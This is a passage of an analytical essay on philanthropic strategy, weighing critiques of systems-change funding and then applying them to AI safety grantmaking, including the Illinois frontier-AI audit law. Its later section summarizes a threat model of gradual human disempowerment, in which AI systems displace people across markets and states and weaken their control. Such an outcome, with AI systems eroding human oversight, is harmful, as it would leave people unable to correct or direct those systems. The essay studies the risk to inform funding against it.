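Kevin Starr, who runs the Mulago Foundation, argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that systems change is a poor guide to most of the work funders need to do. He thinks it is too hard to know whether a system is changing, and that attempts to deal with every root cause turn into complicated projects that nobody can repeat elsewhere. He also thinks funders can't resist assembling the grand coalitions that systems change requires, although they aren't good at it. Most of the high-impact ideas he has seen use an existing system without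 changing it.

Starr would rather fund "scalable solutions", which must work well, address a big problem, be simple enough for a large organization to run, and be cheap enough for someone to keep paying for. His main example is community health workers. Over four decades, many programs relied on volunteers with little support and few supplies, and most of those programs failed. More recently, groups such as Last Mile Health and Muso have developed versions that give workers a salary, training, supervision and reliable supplies of medicine. Governments can run and pay for these programs, and the groups behind them formed their own coalition without a funder organizing it.

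One could reply to Starr that paying health workers who used to be volunteers does change a system, at least in FSG's terms, since it changes practices and resource flows. He would probably say that the government is the same as before, in which case the disagreement is mostly about words. A more practical difficulty is that his approach needs an organization willing to carry out the solution, and sometimes that organization is causing the problem. A school board that wants to suspend more boys won't adopt a program for suspending fewer, however cheap it is.

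His tests can also mislead. He says a 3 percent rise in income might not be worth bothering with, but a program that achieves it for a dollar a person could be one of the best grants available. The price test can mislead too, because a model that costs what a government currently pays may leave out what the poorest patients need. In *Scale Right, Not Cheap and Easy*, published in 2026, Ari Johnson recalls working with a group in Mali that brought free care to patients' doorsteps, and watching people die because they got care too late. A government that finds free care too expensive might charge a small fee, which would make the program easier to expand but keep some of the poorest patients away.

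Starr's best point is about measurement. Suppose our foundation could spend $20,000 on a first stage to learn which one in five campaigns had any chance of winning, then spend the other $80,000 only on those. The average cost per campaign would fall to $36,000 for the same 400 days, or about 1,100 days for each $100,000. That would make the campaign clearly better than the mediator, whose figure would rise to at most about 830 days if she were tested the same way. But this works only if the early signs are reliable. A funder can count lost school days after one term of a pilot program, but may have to judge a campaign by a legislator's friendly remark.

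Starr's foundation works roughly this way. According to Devex's *Mulago Foundation chief on why he's done with gobbledygook*, it funds an organization when it believes a solution can reach a large scale and leaves when it stops believing that. Starr doesn't reject deep work. He calls changing systems "noble and necessary" and says that every scalable solution eventually needs help from above, such as a change in policy. He objects to people confusing changing systems with scaling a solution.

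### Smaller steps and smaller bets

Odin Mühlenbein, of the social entrepreneurs' network Ashoka, disagrees with both Starr and the people Starr criticizes. He argues in *Systems Change—Big or Small?* that a change can be systemic without being large. For instance, the organization Cántaro Azul wants all Mexicans to have access to clean water, but its immediate goal is a feedback loop between the people who design rural water programs and the communities that use them. Truckers Against Trafficking gets anti-trafficking lessons into American truckers' training. Mühlenbein thinks large goals are too general to plan around and can often be reached only through targeted changes like these. In a later interview, *The Case for Smaller, More Humble Systemic Interventions*, he added that the smaller changes have to come in the right order.

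This raises the expected value of deep work, because a small step can be worth something even if the large change never comes. If our campaign also has a 30 percent chance of making districts publish their suspensions, and publication alone would save 500 days, the grant's expected value rises by 150 days, from 400 to 550, which is slightly more than the mediator's.

But some changes don't divide into useful steps. The Midwestern funders in RE-AMP concluded that they had to close coal plants and replace the power at the same time. A looser definition also makes relabeling easier. Mühlenbein asks for a clear account of how the small change promotes the large one, which would help if funders insisted on it. His examples all come from entrepreneurs whom Ashoka supports, so they show that such projects exist but not how often the steps lead to the large change.

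Seelos, Farley and Rose (2021), in *The "thou shalt nots" of systems change*, also favor smaller bets, but because they think funders treat societies as engineers treat machines. They recall that in 1966 Senator Gaylord Nelson asked why the people who could put a man in space couldn't also keep him out of jail. Within a few years, selling systems analysis to government had become a multibillion-dollar industry. Ida Hoos, a critic at the time, thought that formulas and charts gave systems analysis an unearned "aura of precision".

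Seelos and colleagues held a discussion with senior people from philanthropy and development, who listed similar habits in their own organizations. These organizations assumed they knew in advance how to change a system, ran endless pilot projects, and reported simple figures that hid how messy the work was. The participants also admitted that enthusiasm for systems tools can disguise an unwillingness to change anything else. They couldn't agree whether systems thinking itself is a naive myth.

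The warning applies to the calculation above as much as to any systems map, since a made-up 2 percent can look like knowledge once it is in a table. But a foundation that refuses to write down a number still has to choose. If it picks the campaign over the mediator, it is acting as if the grant adds more than 2.5 points, and a colleague who thinks 0.5 is more likely can dispute that figure far more easily than a general belief in deep change. Seelos and colleagues would also do without fixed timelines and defined end states. This has the same weakness as emergent strategy, since small bets limit losses only if someone eventually stops making them.

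### Is a small team likely to change a large system?

In April 2026, Anurag Behar, chief executive of India's Azim Premji Foundation, attacked the idea more directly in *The myth of systems change*, an essay for India Development Review. In India, he says, systems change increasingly means placing a small team inside a government department. He imagines an organization with perhaps 13 people in a state capital that says it will change the whole state's system within a set time, and he calls that claim "a self-serving delusion". In another example, a few dozen people claim to be changing a state's childcare system because they work with 17,000 childcare centers. If there are 34 of them, each person is responsible for 500 centers and could spend about half a working day a year on each center.

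That arithmetic doesn't quite settle the matter, because the idea of leverage is that a small team may not need to visit the centers. One change in how the state pays or trains its staff could reach all of them. Behar replies, in effect, that such changes mostly don't alter what happens in practice. He says people call a redesigned teacher-training program systems change without knowing whether anything is different in the classroom. A funder could check this by visiting 50 classrooms before and after the redesign, which would cost very little compared with the program.

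Behar also thinks the fashion for systems change does damage. Community leaders with decades of experience tell him that there is less and less money for their work, and that they now doubt its worth or adopt the new language to survive. A funder who looks only at what a grant achieves will miss this harm. If $1 million given to a team in the capital would otherwise have kept ten village organizations open, the grant is the better use of the money only if the team achieves more than those organizations would have. Behar relies on his own conversations and gives no figures for how much money has moved.

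Harsh Shrivastava, a policy expert who has spent 31 years in and around government, replied in *Systems change needs politicians*. He agrees that small teams of advisers don't work. Officials already have more experience than the advisers, and they don't lack money. India's central health budget rose from 331.5 billion rupees in 2015–16 to 892.9 billion in 2024–25, yet he thinks outcomes have barely improved. But he concludes that reformers are talking to the wrong people. Where systems did change, as with free bicycles for schoolgirls in Bihar, he credits sustained political will. He wants charities to approach politicians and to work on officials' rules and incentives, for example by making financial rules more tolerant of failure.

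Shrivastava is probably right that politicians can change things that a department's advisers can't. But he doesn't show that a charity can create political will, and he acknowledges that charities fear punishment if they try. His proposal raises both the possible gain and the possible loss.

### Kramer's change of mind

Mark Kramer, who co-wrote FSG's six-conditions paper, now doubts that foundations can achieve enough with either programs or systems-change strategies. In *Where Strategic Philanthropy Went Wrong* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2024), he and the political writer Steve Phillips argue that philanthropy's attempts to solve social problems have been "astonishingly ineffective". US giving rose from $55 billion in 1980 to $485 billion in 2022, but the poverty rate hardly changed. Even excellent programs are small compared with the need. Nurse Family Partnership, which sends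 nurses to first-time mothers, reaches 55,000 women a year, while low-income families have 1.5 million babies.

Kramer and Phillips think only government works on the necessary scale. They recommend "empowerment philanthropy", which includes cash for poor people, support for communities that solve their own problems, and much more money for voter engagement. FSG began its announcement of a discussion of the article with "Top-down philanthropy is not working," so it seems to have taken the criticism well.

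The replies were less friendly. In *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*, Ruth Levine, then at the Packard Foundation, summarized Kramer and Phillips's evidence as "we still have big social problems". Her sarcasm is fair, because a steady poverty rate can't show what poverty would have been without the grants. Kramer and Phillips mention that it might have been worse, then set the possibility aside. Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky, of the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation, pointed out in Stanford Social Innovation Review that foundations practicing strategic philanthropy had paid for much of the work on cash transfers that the article recommends. They also listed successes the article ignored, including the campaign against polio and the spread of hospice care.

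Buchanan thinks no single approach suits every goal. In *Here We Go Again (and Again and Again)* (2024), he noted that Kramer had promoted four approaches in 25 years, often in tension with each other. Buchanan runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, where Kramer was the founding board chair, and the two have long argued with each other.

Kramer and Phillips's best example shows how tempting leverage can be. The New Georgia Project, with an annual budget of $13 million, coordinated groups that registered and mobilized voters. Turnout among voters of color in Georgia rose from 625,000 in 2016 to 915,000 in 2020. Kramer and Phillips say this increase was decisive in electing two Democratic senators, whose votes made possible the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and health law they value at $500 billion. If the project raised the law's chance of passing by even 0.1 percentage points, its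 share of that value would be $500 million, about 38 times its annual budget.

With a gain that large, almost any guess about probability makes the grant look excellent. The project worked for about a decade, so one year's budget understates the cost. Turnout also rose across the country in 2020. Public spending isn't the same as benefit, and a funder who opposed the law would count the $500 billion as a loss. Congress cut back many of the law's clean-energy credits in 2025. The grants may still have been excellent value by the donors' own standards, but the size of the law doesn't show that they were.

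The article's figures on voter engagement also show how easily neglectedness can be misjudged. Foundations gave only $408 million for voter engagement in 2022, out of $105 billion in grants, but parties and candidates spend billions of dollars trying to get people to vote. A funder who counts only other foundations' grants will think the work is more neglected than it is, and will overestimate what the next dollar can do.

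### Who decides what needs to change?

The examples so far assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a gain. *Systems Change & Deep Equity* (Petty and Leach, 2020) argues that people who try to change systems without attention to race and other inequalities "can cause harm" and leave important parts of the system unchanged. A foundation that wants to correct mental models has to decide whose are mistaken. Our education staff might think that principals need to change their minds about suspension, while some parents think that the school ignores the children whose lessons the disruptive boys interrupt.

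*Feminist Systems Change* (2021) makes a related complaint that funders put resources into new systems-change collaboratives while grassroots women's groups were short of money. It also argues that the field lacked an analysis of power. Both this paper and Petty and Leach draw mainly on experience, so it is hard to know how common the harm is. Petty and Leach think that efforts for equity without systems change don't go far enough either, so they aren't recommending shallow work.

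One reply is that simple gifts raise the same question. *Strategy Done Wrong* recounts that when Bill Gates offered chickens to poor countries, a Bolivian minister said Gates didn't know the country's reality and should apologize. Bolivia could refuse the chickens, but a funder of deep work has more reason to ask people first, because a parent can't refuse a new state law or a change in what her neighbors believe.

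Asking them is harder than it sounds. The Center for Evaluation Innovation says that drawing a fair systems map takes more than including a diverse group, and recommends that those in charge slow down and share or give up power. Our foundation might let a panel of parents, pupils and teachers choose between the campaign and the mediator. The panel's members could disagree, and the majority could be wrong about what would work. But they would know things about the schools that the foundation's staff don't, and the foundation would find out about serious opposition before spending the money.

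### The case for going deep anyway

Donella Meadows made the case for deeper interventions well in a 1995 column, which Ashoka's *Supporting System Changers* (2023) reprints in part. She retold a story about an asylum's entrance exam that puts candidates in a room with gushing faucets. The insane run for the mops and buckets, while the sane turn off the faucets.

Bill Shore and Darell Hammond, who led successful American charities, one for hungry children and one for playgrounds, came to see their own work this way. In *When Good is Not Good Enough*, Shore, Hammond and Celep (2013) write that the problems they were tackling got worse anyway. More than 16 million American children lived in poverty, up from 11.6 million in 2000. Neither charity caused that increase, and the children they helped still benefited. But if a foundation has to pay for the mediator every year for as long as principals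 keep suspending boys, it should compare the campaign with 10 or 20 years of her salary, not one. Shallow help can even prolong a problem. In *Obscure terminology rarely promotes progressive reform*, Maitland Hudson (2016) is otherwise scathing about systems talk but accepts this point, and mentions research suggesting that food banks in Canada may make things worse in the long run.

Shallow gains are also easy to reverse. Kramer and Phillips point out that a larger federal child tax credit helped halve child poverty during the pandemic, and that the rate rose again as soon as the larger credit ended. In Meadows's terms, Congress changed a number and then changed it back. A defender of deep work would say the country would have kept the credit if it believed no child should be poor.

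This is a good argument for asking how long a gain will last, but depth doesn't always make gains last longer. Nelson and Twersky cite an estimate that COVAX, the international program that supplied Covid vaccines, prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. Delivering vaccines is about as shallow as an intervention can be, but no later government can reverse the results the way it can repeal a law. If opponents have a 20 percent chance of repealing our new suspension law at the end of each year, it will last five years on average, so a foundation that expected ten should halve its estimate.

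The other argument for deep work is that program officers have a reason to avoid it even when it is worth more. A program officer who funds ten mediators can expect five successes to show her board. If she funds ten campaigns instead, each with a 2 percent chance of winning because of her grant, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them will. Suppose a win would save 40,000 days, so that each campaign is worth 800 days on average, compared with 500 for each mediator. The campaigns are the better choice, but an officer who wants to keep her job will fund the mediators. Over time, a foundation that renews grants according to countable results will drop some of its most valuable ones, even as its reported results improve every year.

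Kramer and Phillips make a comparison that may worry such a foundation. In 2022, the US fossil fuel industry spent $180 million on lobbying and political contributions, while donors gave $7.5 billion to charities working on climate change. Kramer and Phillips clearly think the industry got more for its money, though they don't measure either effect, and blocking a law is usually easier than passing one. Still, companies that can spend their money as they like evidently don't limit themselves to spending whose results they can count.

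A board can protect deep grants by judging officers on their reasoning and on results across many grants, but this also protects bad strategies. If each campaign's real chance of success were 0.2 percent instead of 2 percent, ten grants would all fail 98 percent of the time instead of 82 percent, so the board could hardly distinguish the two cases after ten failures. It would need earlier evidence, such as whether any legislator who opposed the bill last year now supports it, and it should agree with the officer beforehand on how long to keep paying if none do.

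## What can AI safety funders learn for grants on structural risk?

Structural risk from AI is the risk that comes from incentives, competition and institutions. Funders who want to reduce it have no finished cases to consult, whereas a foundation that works on school suspensions can look up how similar bills and programs turned out. For example, if ten companies each replace their managers with AI because the other nine are doing it, the result could be bad for almost everyone, even if nobody misuses anything and every system works as intended. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control similarly, as unintentional, involving many agents, and having no single defining event.

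### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and governments without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Large social systems such as markets and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
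2. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, which gives them a reason to look after people.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect each other. A company can use its wealth to change the law, and the new law can make it wealthier.
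6. If all the systems drift in the same direction, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, and eventually even to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. Labor receives about 60 percent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent, so American businesses need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income, so they need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

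Suppose a government collects $80 of every $100 in tax from people's work and spending, and the other $20 from AI companies. If it neglects schools and people's taxable income falls by 10 percent, it loses $8. If the shares were reversed, the same neglect would cost it only $2. In Meadows's terms, this negative feedback loop would be three-quarters weaker. Voters could still punish the government, but it would have much less financial reason to care about schools.

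Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They also expect competition to make restraint difficult, since a company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would give employers another reason to use AI.

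Kulveit and colleagues use the kind of systems thinking Forrester practiced, although they cite neither him nor Meadows. Like a causal-loop map, their argument gives the direction of each effect but not its size. They propose four kinds of response.

| Response | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | AI's share of GDP; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes; how complex new laws are | There are few outside standards for how well a social system serves people |
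| Limit AI's influence | Mandatory human oversight; taxes on AI revenue; limits on what AI systems may own | Limits sacrifice economic value, so companies and countries have a reason to evade them |
| Strengthen human influence | Faster democratic processes; AI delegates that represent a person's interests; forecasting tools | More direct control might not serve people better in the long run |
| Align whole systems | Basic research on how institutions made up of people and AI could keep serving people | Nobody has a compelling picture of the goal |

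"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that limits on AI's influence will mostly be "stopgaps", and says that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The response it considers most fundamental would therefore be the hardest for a funder to turn into grants. Measuring human influence is easier to fund and to judge, but it doesn't restore influence that people have already lost.

### Would people let it happen?

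Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička thinks the scenario shows a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition." But people act on how they interpret events. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and beliefs about AI could likewise change events before the technology arrives. Some groups would organize against AI and others against those groups, so adoption might slow, reverse, or take a different course in different countries.

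This is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice the process and work together to stop it. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and that governments with AI-run police could break up protests before they had any effect. They also describe several corrective loops, which they expect AI to weaken.

But they don't compare how fast opposition would grow with how fast it would lose its means of pressure, though their conclusion depends on this comparison. A general strike could work well if AI had taken 20 percent of jobs, and hardly at all if it had taken 90 percent. Jedlička doesn't make the comparison either, and he offers his historical analogies mainly as illustrations.

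A funder who accepts his objection can still pay for the staff and information that unions, consumer groups and local governments would need to act in time and perhaps correct the course. The funder should also expect a campaign against AI to provoke a campaign in favor of it.

### Who funds this work, and how do they choose?

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest AI safety funder of the five discussed here. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. These totals don't show how much goes to structural risk. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, received $68 million over three years and is adding work on the economics of AI, which is at least closely related to structural risk. The largest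 AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend). Kulveit and colleagues think alignment of this kind isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment.

Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that the funder considers importance, neglectedness and tractability together. For riskier grants, it also wants a credible theory of change and people with the right expertise. In a May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one of its grantmakers explained that its AI teams respond to applications, renew and enlarge earlier grants, and recruit founders to fill gaps in the field. The teams turn down some projects that would do good but fall below their bar for return on investment. In January 2026, Coefficient Giving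 closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps, according to a notice copied by Granted AI, a grants listing site.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, backed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, delegates much of its grant selection to outside recommenders. The recommenders and funders rate applicants numerically, and the fund derives its recommendations from those ratings. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports a 2025 total of $34.33 million, well above the expected $10 million to $20 million. For 2026, the fund planned the same range for a main track with six recommenders, plus smaller tracks for "freedom" and "fairness".

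The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* explains that an applicant's total in the 2024 round was the amounts the three tracks recommended plus the allocation of a "synthetic mean recommender". A group working on concentrated power could therefore get money from the freedom track even if the main recommenders weren't interested. The fund also offers to match other people's donations, partly to make its grantees more independent.

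The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran a much smaller program aimed at structural risk. According to its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute offered up to $4 million and funded 13 projects. In one, the news organizations CalMatters and The Markup will track AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. In another, researchers will work out when US agencies should weigh national security in antitrust cases about AI. Outside experts reviewed proposals for relevance and expected impact. Projects could last three years, but the institute commits money one year at a time.

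Its call for proposals discouraged projects that "simply double-down on existing anti-concentration mechanisms" and favored new approaches to problems created by AI. This seems a mistake if a competition agency already has the legal power to act and lacks only technical staff. Funding such staff might be a better use of $300,000 than developing a new mechanism.

The British government's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, funds research on "systemic AI safety", or protecting society and its infrastructure from risks that arise as people use AI. According to the institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*, more than 150 reviewers narrowed more than 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed their merit and potential impact, and the institute chose 20 projects for grants of up to £200,000 each. Computer Weekly reports in *UK government unveils AI safety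 research funding details* that the government set aside £4 million for the first phase and £8.5 million in all.

The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) required applicants to address risks over the next two to five years with work that was innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable. In these grants, "systemic" covers more than structural risk. One project studies how workplaces can counter risks from AI, but another tries to stop AI from revealing where a person took a photo, which is mostly a misuse risk.

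Humanity AI, a group of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur and Packard, will spend $500 million over five years on the arts, labor, democracy, education and security, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* reports that the first grants, in May 2026, totaled more than $18 million. It lists $500,000 for the Center for Democracy and Technology to defend civil rights and the same amount for the Distributed AI Research Institute to build "grassroots knowledge and power". These purposes show whose interests Humanity AI wants to protect more clearly than they show how it compares applicants.

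None of the funders' statements cited here mentions Meadows's ranking or the six conditions, though funders may still use them internally. Ford helped pay for the Shifting Systems Initiative, and Omidyar Network, which co-chairs Humanity AI (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society*, 2025), belongs to the group whose workbook teaches causal-loop mapping. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker says that Coefficient Giving's next hires will be among the "highest-leverage people in AI safety", but he means how much money each of them could direct, not where in a system they would intervene. So there is no record yet of these frameworks improving AI grants, and a funder who adopts one should treat it as an experiment.

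### Should a funder support mandatory audits?

The AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Illinois passed in 2026, is a concrete case for funders. The law requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish a safety framework and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year. The audit requirement applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

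The auditors need technical expertise in AI safety and must assess a developer's internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must show them unredacted documents, as Wilson Sonsini explains. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither can have any other financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

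California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Akerman notes that neither state has a clear way to check whether developers follow them. Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work.

The law addresses structural risk only in part. An auditor won't ask how many people a developer's customers have replaced with AI. But a developer that keeps its safety promises may lose time to a rival that quietly breaks them, and a credible audit would weaken the competitive incentive to break them.

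The audits fit all six of FSG's conditions:

| Condition | How audits fit |
|---|---|
| Policies | The state law and each developer's safety framework |
| Practices | How developers test models and keep records, and how auditors check them |
| Resource flows | Fees, trained auditors and published findings |
| Relationships and connections | Contact between developers, auditors and state officials |
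| Power dynamics | Who chooses the auditor, and who can punish a violation |
| Mental models | Whether executives see the framework as a promise or as publicity |

Meadows's list doesn't settle the matter either. The legal duty is a rule (rank 5), the published findings are an information flow (rank 6), the audit is part of a negative feedback loop (rank 8), and the size of the fine is a number (rank 12). An advocate could describe the grant as a change in power or mental models, while a skeptic could dismiss it as paperwork.

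Suppose a funder has $2 million and can train auditors, pay a watchdog to read the published reports, or campaign for a stronger law. To choose, it would need to know:

- how many developers the law will cover, and how many competent auditors they could hire without the grant
- how often developers break their own frameworks, and how often an auditor would notice
- what developers do after a bad report
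- whether the frameworks are demanding enough to prevent serious harm
- how likely Congress or a court is to block the law before audits begin
- what other funders and the developers themselves will pay for

The first item matters because the law already requires developers to pay for audits. If good auditors would enter the market anyway, training them adds little. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker listed "additional specialized third-party auditors" among the projects the field still needs. This suggests that there is a shortage, but also that another funder may soon fill it.

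A rough calculation shows how much the other facts matter. Suppose the law covers six developers that together commit two serious violations of their frameworks a year. Suppose also that the $2 million grant raises the share of violations auditors detect from 30 to 50 percent, and that developers fix half of what auditors find. The grant then leads to 0.2 extra corrections a year, or one every five years. If developers fix 90 percent of what auditors find, the figure rises to 0.36. If violations are ten times rarer and developers still fix half, it falls to 0.02, or one every fifty years.

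The fines may do little to make developers fix problems. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, those are about 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue. Developers also have to publish a summary and a redacted report, and bad publicity from these could cost them more than the fines. If so, funding a watchdog to explain the reports to journalists and customers might be better than funding more training.

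Audits could also encourage developers to promise less, because auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework, and a weaker framework is easier to follow. Legislators might then read a clean report on a weak framework as proof of safety and see no need for a stricter law. A funder could check whether frameworks are weakening by comparing those developers publish in 2027 with those they publish in 2029. If the later ones are vaguer, work on minimum standards should come before training more auditors.

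### What should funders do differently?

A funder that wants to try a systems framework should first have its program officers write down the grants they would make without it. Hewlett didn't publish such a list before it mapped Congress, so outsiders can't tell which of its grants, if any, the map changed. The table below shows a made-up example for a $10 million budget.

| Grant | Planned before the analysis | After the analysis |
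|---|---|---|
| Research on the economics of AI | $4 million | $4 million |
| Fellowships in AI policy | $3 million | $1 million |
| Measures of human influence | $2 million | $2 million |
| Audit methods and training | $1 million | $1 million |
| Help for unions and consumer groups to respond to automation | $0 | $2 million |

The analysis redirected at most $2 million, and perhaps less, because an officer could have heard about the unions from a grantee in the meantime. A fund with several recommenders could test whether the analysis changes their decisions by randomly assigning half of them to do it while the other half read the same applications without it. With six recommenders, one round would provide little evidence, but a difference that appeared in several rounds would be worth taking seriously.

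The analysis should also list which grants to start and which to stop. FSG's worksheet has no question about what to stop, and a funder whose budget is growing can easily avoid the issue. If a budget triples and a program's share falls from 30 to 15 percent, the program still gets 50 percent more money, and nobody has to tell its staff that it matters less. Funders should therefore compare shares as well as totals, and say which existing grants they would drop if the budget stopped growing.

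After a year or two, outside coders can check for relabeling with the blind test described earlier. For AI grants, funders should first remove words such as "systemic" and "structural" from the project descriptions, because the British program for "systemic" safety funded both the workplace project and the photo project. The coders should then sort projects by whether they aim at incentives, competition and institutions or at the behavior of one system.

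Each grant should also come with a written statement of what would end it. For the auditor training, the funder could give trained and untrained auditors the same company records, with ten hidden violations. If the trained auditors find no more than the others, the funder should stop paying for that course or change it. Ending the grant because no auditor has found a violation on the job would be a poor test, since there may have been none to find.

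This needn't slow a funder down much. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant for an institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety, and a grantmaker needs only an hour to write a paragraph about when to stop. The blind test and outside evaluations take longer. A funder with little staff time, which Coefficient Giving says is the main limit on its own impact, might use them on a random tenth of its grants.

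Finally, funders should pay for evaluation by people who didn't write the framework and don't sell it. Kania and colleagues chose their own examples, and the Shifting Systems Initiative commissioned the evaluation of its own work. Independent evaluators are harder to find in AI safety, because one who criticizes the largest funder may need a grant from it next year. One solution is for a second funder to choose the evaluator, with the money paid in advance and a promise to publish the results whatever they are.

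A funder can build some evaluation into how it chooses grants. The AI Safety Institute told applicants that it might use partial randomization when shortlisting. A funder could go further and draw lots among proposals that reviewers can't rank. Suppose it has 40 of these and enough money for 20. If 15 of the funded projects go ahead, and 9 of the unfunded ones do so with money from elsewhere, the grants made possible about 6 projects rather than 15. This comparison would measure the effect of the money but not that of the framework, and funders need to know both.

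### How far does the comparison hold?

Systems-change frameworks are meant for finding what holds an existing problem in place. Most of the harm in gradual disempowerment hasn't happened yet, so a group filling in FSG's worksheet would have little to diagnose. It could instead ask what now keeps institutions responsive to people, and what would weaken it. Under "resource flows", for instance, the group might write that the government depends on taxes from people's work. It could then measure the share of government revenue from those taxes every year, and decide in advance how large a fall would call for action.

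AI safety funders may also have much less time than earlier systems-change funders had. Building Healthy Communities had ten years and changed its goals along the way, and RE-AMP spent its first year on analysis. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years. If a funder has only three years in which its grants can make a difference, a year of mapping would take a third of that time. But powerful AI and the loss of human influence may not arrive at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands over control and dies out, with most of that probability on a handover between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's estimate, but even a funder who put the chance at 5 percent would be unlikely to choose a ten-year learning process.

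AI safety also has few funders, and one is much larger than the rest. The Future of Life Institute's program on concentrated power is worth less than half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. RE-AMP, by contrast, could divide its work among eight funders, and if one had misjudged its part, the other seven might have noticed. If the largest AI safety funder adopts a framework, applicants will quickly learn its vocabulary whether or not they find it useful. A public list of planned grants is therefore more valuable in AI safety, and smaller funders have a good reason to use different methods.

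The lack of past cases is probably the hardest difference to deal with. No society has automated most of its work. A program officer can still look for evidence about single steps in the argument, such as whether governments that rely more on oil revenue spend less on schools, or whether companies change their behavior after a bad audit. The whole scenario becomes less likely if several steps fail such tests, but even if they all pass, she still won't know whether they would combine as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

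These differences can support acting early, even though they may seem to favor waiting. Kulveit and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that even with a slow decline "near-term choices may determine whether we will go down a track" that leads to it. By their account, people have more influence now than they will after AI takes over much of the work, and companies now have less money to spend against new rules. Jedlička, who disagrees with them on much else, also expects path dependence and lock-in, in which early choices become hard to reverse. In the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, the British government gave a similar reason for its grants, saying it wanted to start the research "now before more advanced AI models are developed and deployed."

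On this view, funders should support work on rules and norms first because these are still cheap to change. Suppose spending $1 million today would raise the chance of passing a good law by 2 percentage points, while spending it in five years would raise that chance by only 0.2 points because more companies will have something to lose. Even if a law written today has a 60 percent chance of addressing the wrong problem and doing nothing, acting now is worth 0.8 points, four times as much as waiting. If that chance is 95 percent, acting now is worth 0.1 points, half as much as waiting, and the funder should wait and learn.

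This is a good argument for early work on rules that are fairly clearly a step in the right direction, such as requiring developers to disclose more. It is weaker for rules that could do harm, because lock-in would preserve a bad law as well as a good one. A mandatory review date would help because it makes legislators reconsider the law without ending it if they do nothing, as an expiry date would.

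Before the Illinois audits begin in 2028, a funder could pay researchers to record what each developer has promised and, as far as outsiders can tell, whether it has kept those promises. That record would make it much easier to tell later what the audits changed.
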